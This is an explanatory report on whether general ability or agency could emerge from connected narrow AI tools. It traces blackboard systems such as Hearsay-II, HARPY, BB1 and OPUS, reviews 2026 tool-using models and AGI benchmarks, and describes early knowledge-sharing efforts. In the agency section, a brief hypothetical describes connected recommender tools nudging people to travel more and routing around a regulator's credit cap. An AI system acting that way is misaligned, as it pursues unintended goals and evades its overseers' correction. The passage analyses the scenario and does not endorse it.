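# Could general agency emerge from interconnected narrow AI tools?

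## What the question asks

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does one bounded kind of job, such as recognising speech, searching for flights or playing Go. Since the 1970s researchers have connected these programs so that each can use the others' results. Some of them predicted that the connections would eventually produce something none of the programs had: general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the mental tasks people do, or even an agent with its own goals. In the 1970s programs posted partial answers to a shared memory, in the 1990s they exchanged statements in a common formal vocabulary, and since about 2022 they have often been connected through a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

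The question matters to developers and regulators, who can test a program before it goes into use. If an ability or a goal can arise from the connections between programs, even good tests of each program on its own will miss it.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a working definition of "narrow": when the context or task changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. A flight search that handles Lisbon and Lima equally well is still narrow, because it cannot look up a train.

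### Components, coordinators and agents

A component is a program that does one bounded kind of task and is connected to others. A coordinator is whatever decides which component acts next. It can be a person clicking from one program to another, a schedule that a programmer wrote in advance, a market in which programs bid for work, or a language model.

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Although this task sounds as narrow as chess, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so people can ask an open-ended range of things of the finished model. Musser reports his argument in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026.

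By itself, a language model only produces output, so it cannot search for a flight. A tool call lets it request the search from other software. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the steps. The application's developer lists the available tools and the form of their inputs and outputs. When a tool is needed, the model produces a structured request, such as the name of the flight search tool with a route and a date. The application's code, or Anthropic's servers, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it to answer or to request another tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model determines when to call a tool from the user's request and the tool's description.

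"AI agent" is a looser term. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and compared OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that books a trip at one click might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't under Anthropic's, which requires the language model to be the coordinator. In this report, an AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it make tool calls, one after another, towards a goal someone gave it.

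### Four claims about one small system

Suppose a developer connects a calendar, a flight search and a payment program so that a traveller can book a trip. People who describe what this achieves may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim, coverage, is that the connected components can together do every task that at least one of them can do alone. The traveller can see free days, look up fares or pay a bill from one window. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the sets of tasks that the three programs can do alone, the system can do everything in T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ T₃. This requires only a coordinator that sends each request to the right program, though a bad coordinator can fail to do so.

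The composition claim is that the system can do at least one task outside that union. Booking a trip is such a task, since the calendar has no fare data and the flight search cannot make payments. But a script of a few lines can do it by getting the next free weekend from the calendar, passing the dates to the flight search, and sending the cheapest fare to the payment program. Programmers call this a fixed pipeline because the programmer sets the steps in advance, and the composition claim is plainly true of it. The claim is also true of nearly all software, which consists of routines that together do what none of them does alone. So showing only that connected programs did something none could do alone establishes very little.

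Now the traveller asks whether it would be cheaper to move Friday's meeting than to fly on Saturday. The same three programs hold most of what is needed, but the script has no way to check the fares first and the calendar second. The generality claim is that connected components can do new tasks like this one, for which nobody planned the combination. One success would not establish this, because the builders may have anticipated that question. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with single systems in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They call for private test tasks that the system has not seen before, varied in structure and format, and checked by an independent third party.

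Agency here means pursuing a goal as circumstances change, especially in ways the designer did not list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, hold that an entity must pursue a goal to count as an agent, and that more capable agents break goals into subgoals and adapt their strategies as circumstances change. Lassiter and Bent point out that purely reactive systems, which run on condition-and-action rules, can act only in situations that someone considered in advance. For example, a script with a rule for cancelled flights will rebook after a cancellation but stop when a strike shuts Lisbon airport. A system that responds to the strike by trying flights to Porto and checking whether Monday's meeting can start later shows agency in this sense.

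Connected tools that book a flight are pursuing the traveller's goal. The agency claim is the much stronger one that the connected whole pursues goals that belong to it and not merely to one of its parts or users. For example, the flight search might learn to rank first the fares that people buy, the calendar to suggest the gaps that people accept, and the payment program to offer credit where a purchase tends to follow. Together they might push people to travel more, though no developer wanted that and no component has it as a target. If a regulator then caps the credit and travel falls back, the push was a side effect. But if the three programs settle into another way of producing the same result, and do so again after the next obstacle, there begins to be a case that the whole has a goal. This test is rough, and philosophers have stricter ones for when a group counts as one agent.

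Each claim takes more evidence than the one before it, but agency does not include generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, three of which bear on the point:

| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |

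On the generality scale, 1 means a single task with no transfer even to closely related ones, 2 a family of related tasks, 3 several domains that draw on different abilities, 4 most human cognitive domains and 5 all of them. The Waymo car scores well above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on generality, so a network could become more of an agent without becoming more general. Claude with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and goal complexity but no higher on generality. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit stronger reasoning for the gain in goal complexity. But it fits the idea that tools mostly extend what a model can reach, while its generality comes from the model itself.

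### Emergence and assembly

An ability of the connected system is emergent if nobody designed it into the system. Otherwise it is assembled, as is everything the trip script does.

Writers on AI also use "emergent" in related senses that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) apply it to capabilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Surprise is weaker evidence of emergence than it seems, because in a large system the person who is surprised may just not know what another team wrote. Others use the word for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that some of those jumps may be artefacts of how researchers measured them. Closer to the present question,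 they also distinguish groups of AI systems that somebody deliberately designs and orchestrates from groups that form through the market dynamics of AI services and tools.

A language model that controls a calendar, a flight search and a payment program is an intermediate case, and harder to classify. Asked about moving Friday's meeting, it may well give a good answer. If it does, the system has passed one small test of generality, because nobody planned that combination of tools. But the model's developers trained it to choose and order tools in general, so it could combine them before anyone connected the other programs. It would therefore be wrong to say that general ability emerged from the three narrow programs. One check is to replace the model with a script and see whether the ability disappears, then to give the model the same fares and dates as plain text and see whether the ability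 remains.

The connecting software still matters. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the system must work out the aim for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

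Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the pieces and partly because people use them together. They concede that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. A history test given to a system with internet access measures its ability to search rather than its memory. This is a serious drawback for the question of emergence, because a score for the whole system does not show which part produced it.

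### What to ask of any connected system

Three questions help locate an ability or a goal within the system: what determines the next step, how the parts interpret each other's outputs, and where the goal comes from.

In the trip script, the programmer chose every step beforehand, whereas in an AI agent the model chooses steps as it works. In other designs, no single part is in charge, and each component acts when it finds something it can use or when the price is acceptable. If one part makes all the choices, it is the first place to look for the source of any cleverness the system shows.

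Understanding is a more mundane problem, but many plans have failed because of it. The calendar writes 7 March as 03/07, which the flight search reads as 3 July. "Free" means an empty afternoon in one program and a price of zero in another. A programmer can write a converter for each pair of components, but n components make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for the trip and 4,950 for a hundred programs. If everybody agrees on a common vocabulary, each component needs only one translation. A language model can often work from a description of each tool in ordinary English, though it may misread the description.

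So far, the goal mostly comes from people, even at the frontier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, while human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. But a system that can pick its own subgoals can do things that no user requested, without having any final goal of its own. The traveller, for example, asked to be in Lisbon on Monday but did not ask anyone to move a meeting.

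### How general are the models of 2026?

Breadth and skill are separate scales. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a grid that separates narrow systems from general ones and grades each by performance: "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". A grammar checker, for example, is expert and narrow. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as general and emerging, and placed no general system at a higher level. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that their 2025 update still rated no general system above emerging.

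Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a single percentage instead. They compare AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness, though both models are now old. Burnell and colleagues prefer to score each of ten faculties separately, including memory, attention and reasoning. Each score is the share of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. A total can hide a serious weakness in one faculty, and a system with such a weakness will probably fail at some things that most people can do.

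*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found largely the same weaknesses across the systems it measured. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning and simulating actions were among the weakest. Planning is the ability a coordinator needs most. However, the best performers in that comparison were two Gemini 3 models, and Astra is a later system.

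After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither defined the term, and the AGI Society observes that no generally accepted test exists. Genewein and colleagues, who define AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The disagreement is about where to draw the line for AGI. There is little doubt that the leading single models of 2026 are too broad to count as narrow tools, since they work across mathematics, programming, science and computer use without anyone reprogramming them in between.

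A network of such models is therefore a different case from a network of narrow programs. If a calendar, a flight search and a payment program together showed real breadth, it would have to come from the coordinator or the connections, since the three programs have none. But an agent that runs on a model like Astra is already broad on its own. This also matters for the patchwork hypothesis, the view that general AI may first appear as a network of agents none of which is general alone, because capable agents that are clearly narrow are no longer easy to find. Networks of broad models need a higher baseline, which is the best single member working alone with the same tools and computing budget as the network.

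## Blackboard systems, 1971 to the 1990s

In 1971 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a five-year programme to make computers understand connected speech. Its targets included a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences. Hearsay-II, one of the programs that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University wrote in response, became the first blackboard system. In such a system, many components work on one problem without calling each other directly. Each reads partial solutions from a shared data store, the blackboard, and adds its own.

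Oliver Selfridge had described a forerunner, Pandemonium, in 1958. It was a design for recognising patterns such as letters, in which small programs he called demons each look for one feature and shout louder the better it fits. Demons above them add up the shouts for each letter, and a final demon picks the loudest. Evidence travels only upwards in Pandemonium, whereas on a blackboard a guess about a whole phrase can also lead a program to go back and look for a particular word in the sound.

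In his 1991 article *Blackboard Systems*, Corkill compares a blackboard system to a group of specialists in front of a real blackboard. Each specialist watches until the others have written something she can build on, then adds a line. She doesn't need to know who else is in the room. If several come forward at once, a manager decides who goes first. Corkill argues that the manager is essential, and that programs sharing a database are not a blackboard system unless something separate from them chooses the next step. The design therefore had a coordinator from the start, and much of its later history concerns what people had to put into that coordinator.

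### How Hearsay-II worked

Speech is hard to decode because almost every stretch of sound fits several interpretations. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) gives the example of a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has to choose between four phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Grammar might settle one of these doubts, and a closer look at the sound might settle the other. Hearsay-II's designers therefore put each kind of knowledge into a separate component called a knowledge source. Each knowledge source has a condition, which describes when it can contribute, and an action, which describes what it then does.

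The team wrote about 40 knowledge sources in three years, and each took one or two people between two months and three years to write. The September 1976 version used 13. One cut the sound into segments, another identified possible words from syllables, and a third predicted which words could come before or after a given phrase.

These programs posted hypotheses on a blackboard with levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, sequences of words, and phrases. A hypothesis at the word level might be that the speaker said "today" between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds into the recording. Each hypothesis had a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Contradictory hypotheses could stay on the blackboard until the evidence favoured one of them.

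Erman and Lesser (1978) point out in *Hearsay-II* that the components had to be independent enough that anyone could add or remove one without changing the rest, yet they also had to correct each other's mistakes. These requirements pull against each other, but the blackboard meets both because a component responds to a hypothesis regardless of which component posted it. For example, a new syllable triggers the word-guessing component, so the person who wrote the syllable component doesn't need to know that the word-guessing component exists.

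This produces far more work than a computer can do, and more than 200 tasks were often waiting. A scheduler calculated a priority for each task and ran the one with the highest. The priority depended on the hypotheses that had triggered the task, a short description of what the task would probably add, and the state of the search, including how long the best hypotheses had gone without growing into larger ones. Each task changed the blackboard, so the scheduler then recalculated the priorities. The designers called this opportunistic problem solving. The system could work from the sound up to words or from the grammar down to the sound, depending on where the evidence was best at that moment.

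The scheduler contained no facts about particular knowledge sources, so they were easy to swap. But people set the scheduler's parameters after watching training runs. They also wrote two knowledge sources solely to control how many guesses the others posted and to let weaker candidates onto the blackboard if the search stalled.

### One question, from sound to database query

Hearsay-II's task was to answer spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. Erman and colleagues trace a 2.25-second recording of one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through 39 steps.

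The first programs cut it into segments and grouped these into possible syllables. The word-guessing program used the syllables to post 90 words from a vocabulary of 1,011. Four were right ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), but "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

Another program then searched for words that could be adjacent in both time and grammar. It posted four fragments: "are" at the start of the question (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85), and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The designers called such fragments islands because the search extended outwards from them.

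After "are", the grammar allowed 292 words, and the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's designers, was rated highest, at 85. The correct word, "any", was rated only 65. A search that went from left to right and followed the ratings would have continued with "Are Reddy". But neither word scored high enough for the scheduler to continue from that end of the sentence, so it ran the tasks for "and Feldman" instead. The grammar allowed 100 words before that phrase, the sound ruled out 76, and "Feigenbaum" was rated highest, at 80. The scheduler gave "Feigenbaum" a higher priority than "Reddy", despite its lower rating, because it covers much more of the recording.

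The system then tried "by", "about", "cite" and "not" before "Feigenbaum", and rated "by" the most credible. The program that extends phrases put "any" in front of "by". The fragment "are any" had been on the blackboard for a dozen steps, and because it ended with the same "any", the program joined the two into a complete sentence. The system spent another dozen steps on alternatives such as "Are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped. A last component turned the sentence into an instruction to narrow the current list of papers to those by the two authors.

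The connections had two real benefits. The steps followed an order nobody had written down, and "any" got into the answer although it had ranked far behind a wrong word on sound alone. But people had written the grammar for exactly this kind of query. It used the categories "author", "topic" and "year" instead of general ones such as "noun", which is why so few words could come before "Feigenbaum and Feldman".

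### What the tests measured

At the end of 1976 the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences it had never processed, all from one speaker. It produced the wrong database query for two of them (9%) and got at least one word wrong in 19%. A standard 95% interval for two errors in 23 runs from about 1% to 28%, so the test shows that the system worked but gives only a rough idea of how well.

Comparisons between versions are more informative, because they isolate what the coordinator contributed. In one experiment, the team replaced the scheduler's priorities with a simple cycle that ran every triggered condition and then every action these called for. The share of utterances with any word wrong rose from 29% to 48%, and processing took more than twice as long. This is close to the check proposed earlier for a language model with tools, which is to replace the coordinator and see whether the ability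 disappears. Here about a quarter of the ability disappeared, but the components and the blackboard still got about half of the utterances right without the scheduler's priorities.

A second experiment compared a search that grew from islands anywhere in the sentence with one that started at the first word and moved right. The island search had an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for the left-to-right search. On the utterances that both got right, the island search needed 70% as much processing time. The experiments used different vocabularies, grammars and versions of the system, so these figures cannot be compared with the 29% or the 9%.

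Two other teams in the DARPA programme, at SRI and at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), found that growing from islands was worse than some forms of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues say these results differed from Hearsay-II's because those teams started from single words, whose ratings are unreliable, whereas Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words.

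For the same reason, opportunism was ineffective and harmful at the lower levels. In earlier versions, components acted on a promising segment or syllable as soon as it appeared, but the ratings at those levels were too inaccurate to guide a search. Even at the word level, the guesses included only about 75% of the words spoken, and the correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 wrong competitors. The team therefore went back to a fixed order, producing all the segments first, then all the syllables, then the words. The scheduler chose freely only above the word level. A good part of the final Hearsay-II was thus a pipeline like the one that books the trip in the earlier example.

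The development history is even stronger evidence against the hope that connections supply the intelligence. The first complete configuration, run in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. By the end of the year, a later configuration got 19% wrong with a vocabulary four times as large. Both configurations had a blackboard, independent knowledge sources and a scheduler, but in between people had studied the failures and substantially redesigned the set of knowledge sources.

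### HARPY, the system without cooperating parts

HARPY, Carnegie-Mellon's second entry in the DARPA programme, used the same grammar and the same program for segmenting sound as Hearsay-II. It had a single network instead of separate experts on words and phrases to coordinate. A compiler built the network from the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the rules for how words run together. Each path through the network represented one permitted sentence as a string of speech sounds. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

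HARPY recognised a recording by going through its sounds from left to right, keeping a running score of how well each path matched. At every step it dropped any path whose score fell more than a set margin behind the best one. This method, called beam search, keeps many paths when their scores are close and runs faster when one is clearly ahead. HARPY typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

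The official results of September 1976 were as follows:

| System | Test sentences | Errors of meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 9% (26% with a looser grammar) | 85 |
| HWIM, from BBN | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC, from System Development Corporation | 54 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and the SDC system had different tasks and much less restrictive grammars, so their poor scores are weak evidence about their design. But Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, accept that Hearsay-II's results are directly comparable with HARPY's, since both systems ran on the same tasks and test data. (HARPY's test also appears to have been larger, judging by the numbers of sentences in the table.) HARPY made fewer errors with about a third of the computing, although improvements over the next three months cut Hearsay-II's computing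 from 85 to 60 million instructions.

They offer three explanations. HARPY's search needed so little computation that it could keep weak-looking paths under consideration for longer, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard options early and sometimes discarded the right one. Hearsay-II also had poorer rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Finally, HARPY's developers had debugged and tuned it much more thoroughly, partly because each test run took less computation and partly because they had settled its structure earlier. The poorer rules were a historical accident, and Hearsay-II could have used HARPY's. However, the amount of computation Hearsay-II needed for each step came from the blackboard design, and it also accounts for some of the difference in tuning.

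The designers also concede that generality limits power. Most knowledge sources did their internal reasoning in private data structures suited to their tasks. For example, the Hearsay-II program that checked individual words was in effect a miniature HARPY, with a small network for each word. When the team tried to move such reasoning onto the blackboard, the attempts either failed or made the system intolerably slow.

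Comparison with HWIM shows another drawback of independent components. HWIM's control program had built-in information about how the other parts worked, and under one of its search policies the designers could prove that the first complete sentence it found would be the highest-rated one it could find. Hearsay-II's scheduler had too little information about the components for such a guarantee, so it went on testing "Are Reddy cited by" when the right answer was already on the blackboard.

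Hearsay-II's designers replied that HARPY's approach would not extend to richer tasks, because the network grows very large as the language becomes more complex and developers must force every new kind of knowledge into the same rigid form. They were right that nobody would compile everyday English into a list of permitted sentences. But the developers of later speech recognisers did not turn to cooperating experts. They used statistical models, which search large networks much as HARPY did, with probabilities learned from recordings, and later they used neural networks. These systems handled richer tasks by learning more of their knowledge, and they did not need the blackboard's flexibility to do so.

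### Control on a blackboard of its own

Other researchers soon took up the design. HASP, by Penny Nii, Edward Feigenbaum and others, interpreted underwater sound to work out which ships were present, and further systems analysed protein crystals and images. Each kept the structure of Hearsay-II but replaced its levels and knowledge sources for speech with its own. Between 1977 and 1982 Nii developed AGE, short for "Attempt to Generalize", a framework that programmers could fill with knowledge of their own subject. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, calls such frameworks skeletal systems and distinguishes them from application systems, which have the knowledge for one problem built in.

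A blackboard system still needs a way to decide what to do next. BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth developed at Stanford University, treats that decision as a problem to solve on a second blackboard. Ordinary knowledge sources work on the subject matter, while control knowledge sources post and revise a plan on the second blackboard. The plan contains a broad strategy and narrower decisions about which kinds of action to favour. The scheduler rates every waiting action by how well it fits the current plan. Because the plan is on a blackboard, the system can change it while it works on the problem.

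Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, give an example of this from PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out how the parts of a protein are arranged in space. At the 27th cycle, the action with the highest priority (196) was to fit two spiral sections, helix 2 and helix 3, against each other. It could not run because PROTEAN had not yet fixed helix 3 relative to the rest. PROTEAN therefore placed helix 2, the highest-priority action that was possible (92).

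This triggered two changes of plan. Helix 2 turned out to have too many possible positions to manage, so one control knowledge source posted a decision to thin them out by sampling. Another posted the subgoal of fixing helix 3, because the most valuable action depended on it. PROTEAN fixed helix 3 on cycle 30, dropped the subgoal, thinned out helix 2's positions, and returned to fitting the two helices together.

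Hearsay-II had mixed similar ways of reasoning, but its programmers had to build each one specially for speech, whereas BB1 included them in the framework. This kind of deliberation takes computing time, and the designers had to show that it was worthwhile. *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, a report by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues on a 1987 meeting, describes experiments by Alan Garvey in which the benefits of control reasoning in PROTEAN clearly outweighed the computing time it took. The experiments are good evidence for one application, though Garvey belonged to the group that built it.

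### Did control knowledge carry over?

A general problem solver would need to handle a new subject without someone first writing down how to approach it. BB1 came closer to this than Hearsay-II. It had general control knowledge sources that started a plan, moved it to the next stage and ended it. The one that posted the subgoal about helix 3 was also general, and the developers used it in several systems, including FEATURE, which looks for interesting features in protein structures. ACCORD, a layer between BB1 and PROTEAN, could be used for any problem that consists of arranging objects under constraints.

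So some control knowledge did carry over without rewriting, but it was very broad, such as "if a valuable action lacks a precondition, try to bring the precondition about". People had to write control knowledge sources for PROTEAN that made it build one partial arrangement first, bring all the sections into it, and sample when a section had too many positions. The broad knowledge works anywhere, but it is not enough for a program to work out how to begin on a protein.

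Johnson and Hayes-Roth also mention work on BB1 systems that explained their own actions and learned about them. This work came closest to control knowledge that nobody had to write, but they describe no system that entered a new domain and arrived at a workable strategy on its own. Four years later, Corkill still listed the choice of control method and the control knowledge among the things developers must determine for each application, along with the knowledge sources and the blackboard's structure. He was a founder of a company that sold blackboard software, so he had good reason to mention it if the framework could make these decisions for developers.

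The work grew when researchers spread the components over several computers. In *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, Lesser (1991) looks back on a design in which each agent has only part of the information and exchanges provisional results with the others. Such agents can easily work in an uncoordinated way. Lesser, who had helped design Hearsay-II, describes a series of increasingly sophisticated control mechanisms to prevent this.

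### Blackboards in daily use

In 1985 the chemical company FMC and a partner began work on a blackboard system that went on to advise the operators of a phosphorus furnace. Making phosphorus is a slow and unstable process, and the effects of a wrong setting may not show for a long time. According to Corkill, the program assessed the state of the furnace, simulated what might follow and recommended actions, and FMC planned to install it at three more furnaces. The company called the savings significant but published no figures.

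The Hubble Space Telescope's data pipeline is a better-documented case. *The OPUS Pipeline* (Rose, last updated in 1996) describes how the Space Telescope Science Institute turned signals from the telescope into usable scientific data. An older system had a central controller that sent messages to every program, and if one program died, the whole system could lose track of its state. Its replacement, OPUS, used a directory of empty files as the blackboard, with one file for each observation.

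The file's name showed the state of the work. The letters CCW meant that the first two steps were complete and the observation was waiting for the third. The program for the third step looked for such names and changed the W to a P, for "processing". If another copy of the program had renamed the file first, the renaming failed and the program looked for another observation. When the program finished, it changed the P to a C and put a W in the next position. To add a step, an engineer wrote a short text file specifying which letters should start the new program and which letters it should set.

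OPUS had no scheduler that weighed one action against another. People had fixed the order of the steps, and the system searched only for the next observation in the queue. Whether it was a blackboard system depends on the definition. The participants in the 1987 workshop agreed on three essentials: a shared database, knowledge sources, and a knowledge-based way of choosing between them. OPUS lacks the third. Rose relies on Nii's *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (1986), which holds that the model specifies no control component and that control can sit in the knowledge sources. Under either definition, OPUS is a fixed pipeline, in the sense used in the trip example, that uses a blackboard to pass work from one step to the next.

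OPUS also had a fault that no single program contained. Each program responded only to its own trigger and set the trigger for its neighbour. If A triggers B, B triggers C, C triggers D and D triggers A, an observation can circulate forever even though all four programs work correctly. The institute wrote a separate program to check the triggers for such loops in advance, and a monitor that looked for broken links while the system ran. The loop isn't intelligent, but it is behaviour that comes from the connections between programs, and testing each program alone would miss it.

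### Why the paradigm receded

Critics persistently complained that blackboard systems were too slow. Dodhiawala and colleagues record some who thought them too slow for real-time work, others who thought them too slow for anything but prototypes, and others who thought them too slow to be useful at all. Defenders answered that existing systems were fast enough. The two sides had little way to settle the argument without accepted performance measures, which the participants agreed were needed.

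Two years later Lee Erman, one of the designers of Hearsay-II, suggested that there were so few applications because the advantages of blackboards appear only in complex problems and the design had not been outside the laboratory for long. He also suggested that developers could use a blackboard to explore a problem, then rebuild the program without one once they understood it. Corkill, who reports these views, agreed that this had sometimes happened but put more weight on a shortage of commercial tools and experienced developers. He called the slowness of blackboard systems a myth and expected them to spread as tools became available. They did not become a standard way to build AI systems, so a lack of tools was probably not the main obstacle.

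Erman's point about rebuilding explains more. A blackboard is useful when nobody knows the best order of steps, and running one helps people discover that order. They can then write it down as a fixed procedure, which is faster and easier to check. Hearsay-II's designers had already concluded from HARPY that once a satisfactory method for a particular problem emerges, programmers can compile it and may no longer need the flexible system. The lower levels of Hearsay-II also became a fixed procedure, and OPUS had a fixed order from the beginning.

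This argument applies only to bounded tasks, such as answering questions about a library of abstracts, which people can eventually understand well enough to write down a procedure. A general system would keep encountering problems for which nobody had a procedure, so an opportunistic coordinator should remain useful there. But the coordinator would need good judgement about unfamiliar problems, and programmers had to supply that judgement anew for each application. Some interest in the design continued. Marvin Minsky pictured the mind as a society of simple agents, and researchers have since built blackboards on which language models post partial solutions.

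### The four claims in the blackboard era

Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, claimed to have the first general framework for combining several kinds of knowledge in one problem solver. They expected such systems to play a significant part in the development of AI, but they did not predict that general intelligence would arise from the blackboard. The psychologist Donald Norman went a little further when he wrote that Hearsay-II matched his intuitions about the form of a general structure for thought, though his remark leaves open what that structure would have to contain.

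Coverage is hardly at issue here, because no user wanted a list of syllables or a table of possible next words. Composition is well established, since the knowledge sources could together turn a recording into a database query, which none could do alone. The blackboard system also did more than a simple script would have, since it found a different route through each sentence. However, HARPY did the job better with the same kinds of knowledge, combined in advance by a compiler, so the task did not require components that cooperate as they run.

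The generality claim holds only in a narrow sense. Hearsay-II understood new sentences without anyone having planned the sequence of steps for each, but all of them came from one grammar about one library. It could not have told a user how many syllables she had just spoken. The blackboard held the syllables at their own level, with times and ratings, but the grammar did not contain the question and no component counted syllables. For ships, proteins or furnaces, people wrote new knowledge sources, defined new levels and worked out how to direct the search. Systems for different subjects mainly shared a way of organising programs, and the generality came from the programmers who applied it.

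Agency is harder to judge, because these systems did pursue goals flexibly. If errors kept Hearsay-II from reaching the right sentence from one island, it could reach it from another. PROTEAN set itself the subgoal of fixing helix 3, which no user had requested. By the rough test given earlier, both show something like a goal, but it belonged to identifiable parts rather than to the whole. A programmer who wanted to give either system a different goal would have known which lines to change. In Hearsay-II, the aim of recognising the sentence was built into the scheduler's priority formula, and a single knowledge source decided when the result was good enough to stop. In PROTEAN, the subgoals followed from a strategy that a programmer-written knowledge source had posted on the control blackboard.

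## Shared knowledge bases and agent languages, 1984 to the 2010s

Like the programmers of blackboard systems, nearly everyone else who built expert systems in the 1980s had to write new knowledge for every subject. An expert system has a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules in a formal language, and a reasoner, which draws conclusions from them. Most teams started with an empty knowledge base even when another team had already described much of the same subject. At a Stanford summer project, several researchers found that they had all modelled mechanical devices as modules, ports and connections, but with slightly different names and formalisms.

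*Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (Neches, Fikes and colleagues, 1991) was the manifesto of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme paid for by DARPA and other US funders. It proposed that the builder of a new system start from a library. She would choose an ontology, which is an explicit vocabulary of the things and relations in a subject, with rules for combining the terms. She would add ready-made reasoners for jobs such as scheduling or diagnosis, and write only the knowledge that was new. Her finished system could also query other systems instead of copying their contents. Neches and colleagues compared earlier developers to sculptors, and her to someone who builds houses from bricks and prefabricated walls.

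Researchers in the Knowledge Sharing Effort wanted bigger systems at a lower cost, and they did not predict that general intelligence would come from the connections. But any such prediction depends on programs working together even when the people who wrote them have never met, and the researchers were trying to make that possible. Hearsay-II's components could already cooperate, but one team had designed the blackboard's levels for all of them.

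### Four obstacles and their remedies

Neches and colleagues identified four obstacles:

- Knowledge bases used different formal languages. No single language suits every problem, so people had to recode knowledge by hand to move it.
- Languages of the same family had split into dialects, often for no good reason.
- Programs had no agreed way to send each other a question or return an answer.
- Programs that shared a language could still divide up the world differently. One knowledge base might split objects into physical and abstract ones, while another had categories such as "conscious being" and "non-conscious thing". A traveller belongs somewhere in both schemes, but neither contains anything that tells a program how the categories relate.

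A working group took on each obstacle. To deal with the variety of languages, Richard Fikes and Michael Genesereth of Stanford led the design of the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a version of predicate logic in plain text. In KIF, the statement that every nonstop flight has zero stops could be written as `(forall (?f) (=> (nonstop ?f) (= (stops ?f) 0)))`, where `?f` stands for any flight and `=>` means "implies". Each system needs only one translator into KIF and one out of it, instead of a converter for every other system. The group expected a person to supervise the translation.

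The group that worked on dialects wanted a common specification for each family of languages. Researchers already knew that if a language is expressive enough to be useful, a practical reasoner will miss some of the conclusions that follow. The group therefore planned a small inner language in which a reasoner could find every conclusion, within a larger outer language in which it would miss some.

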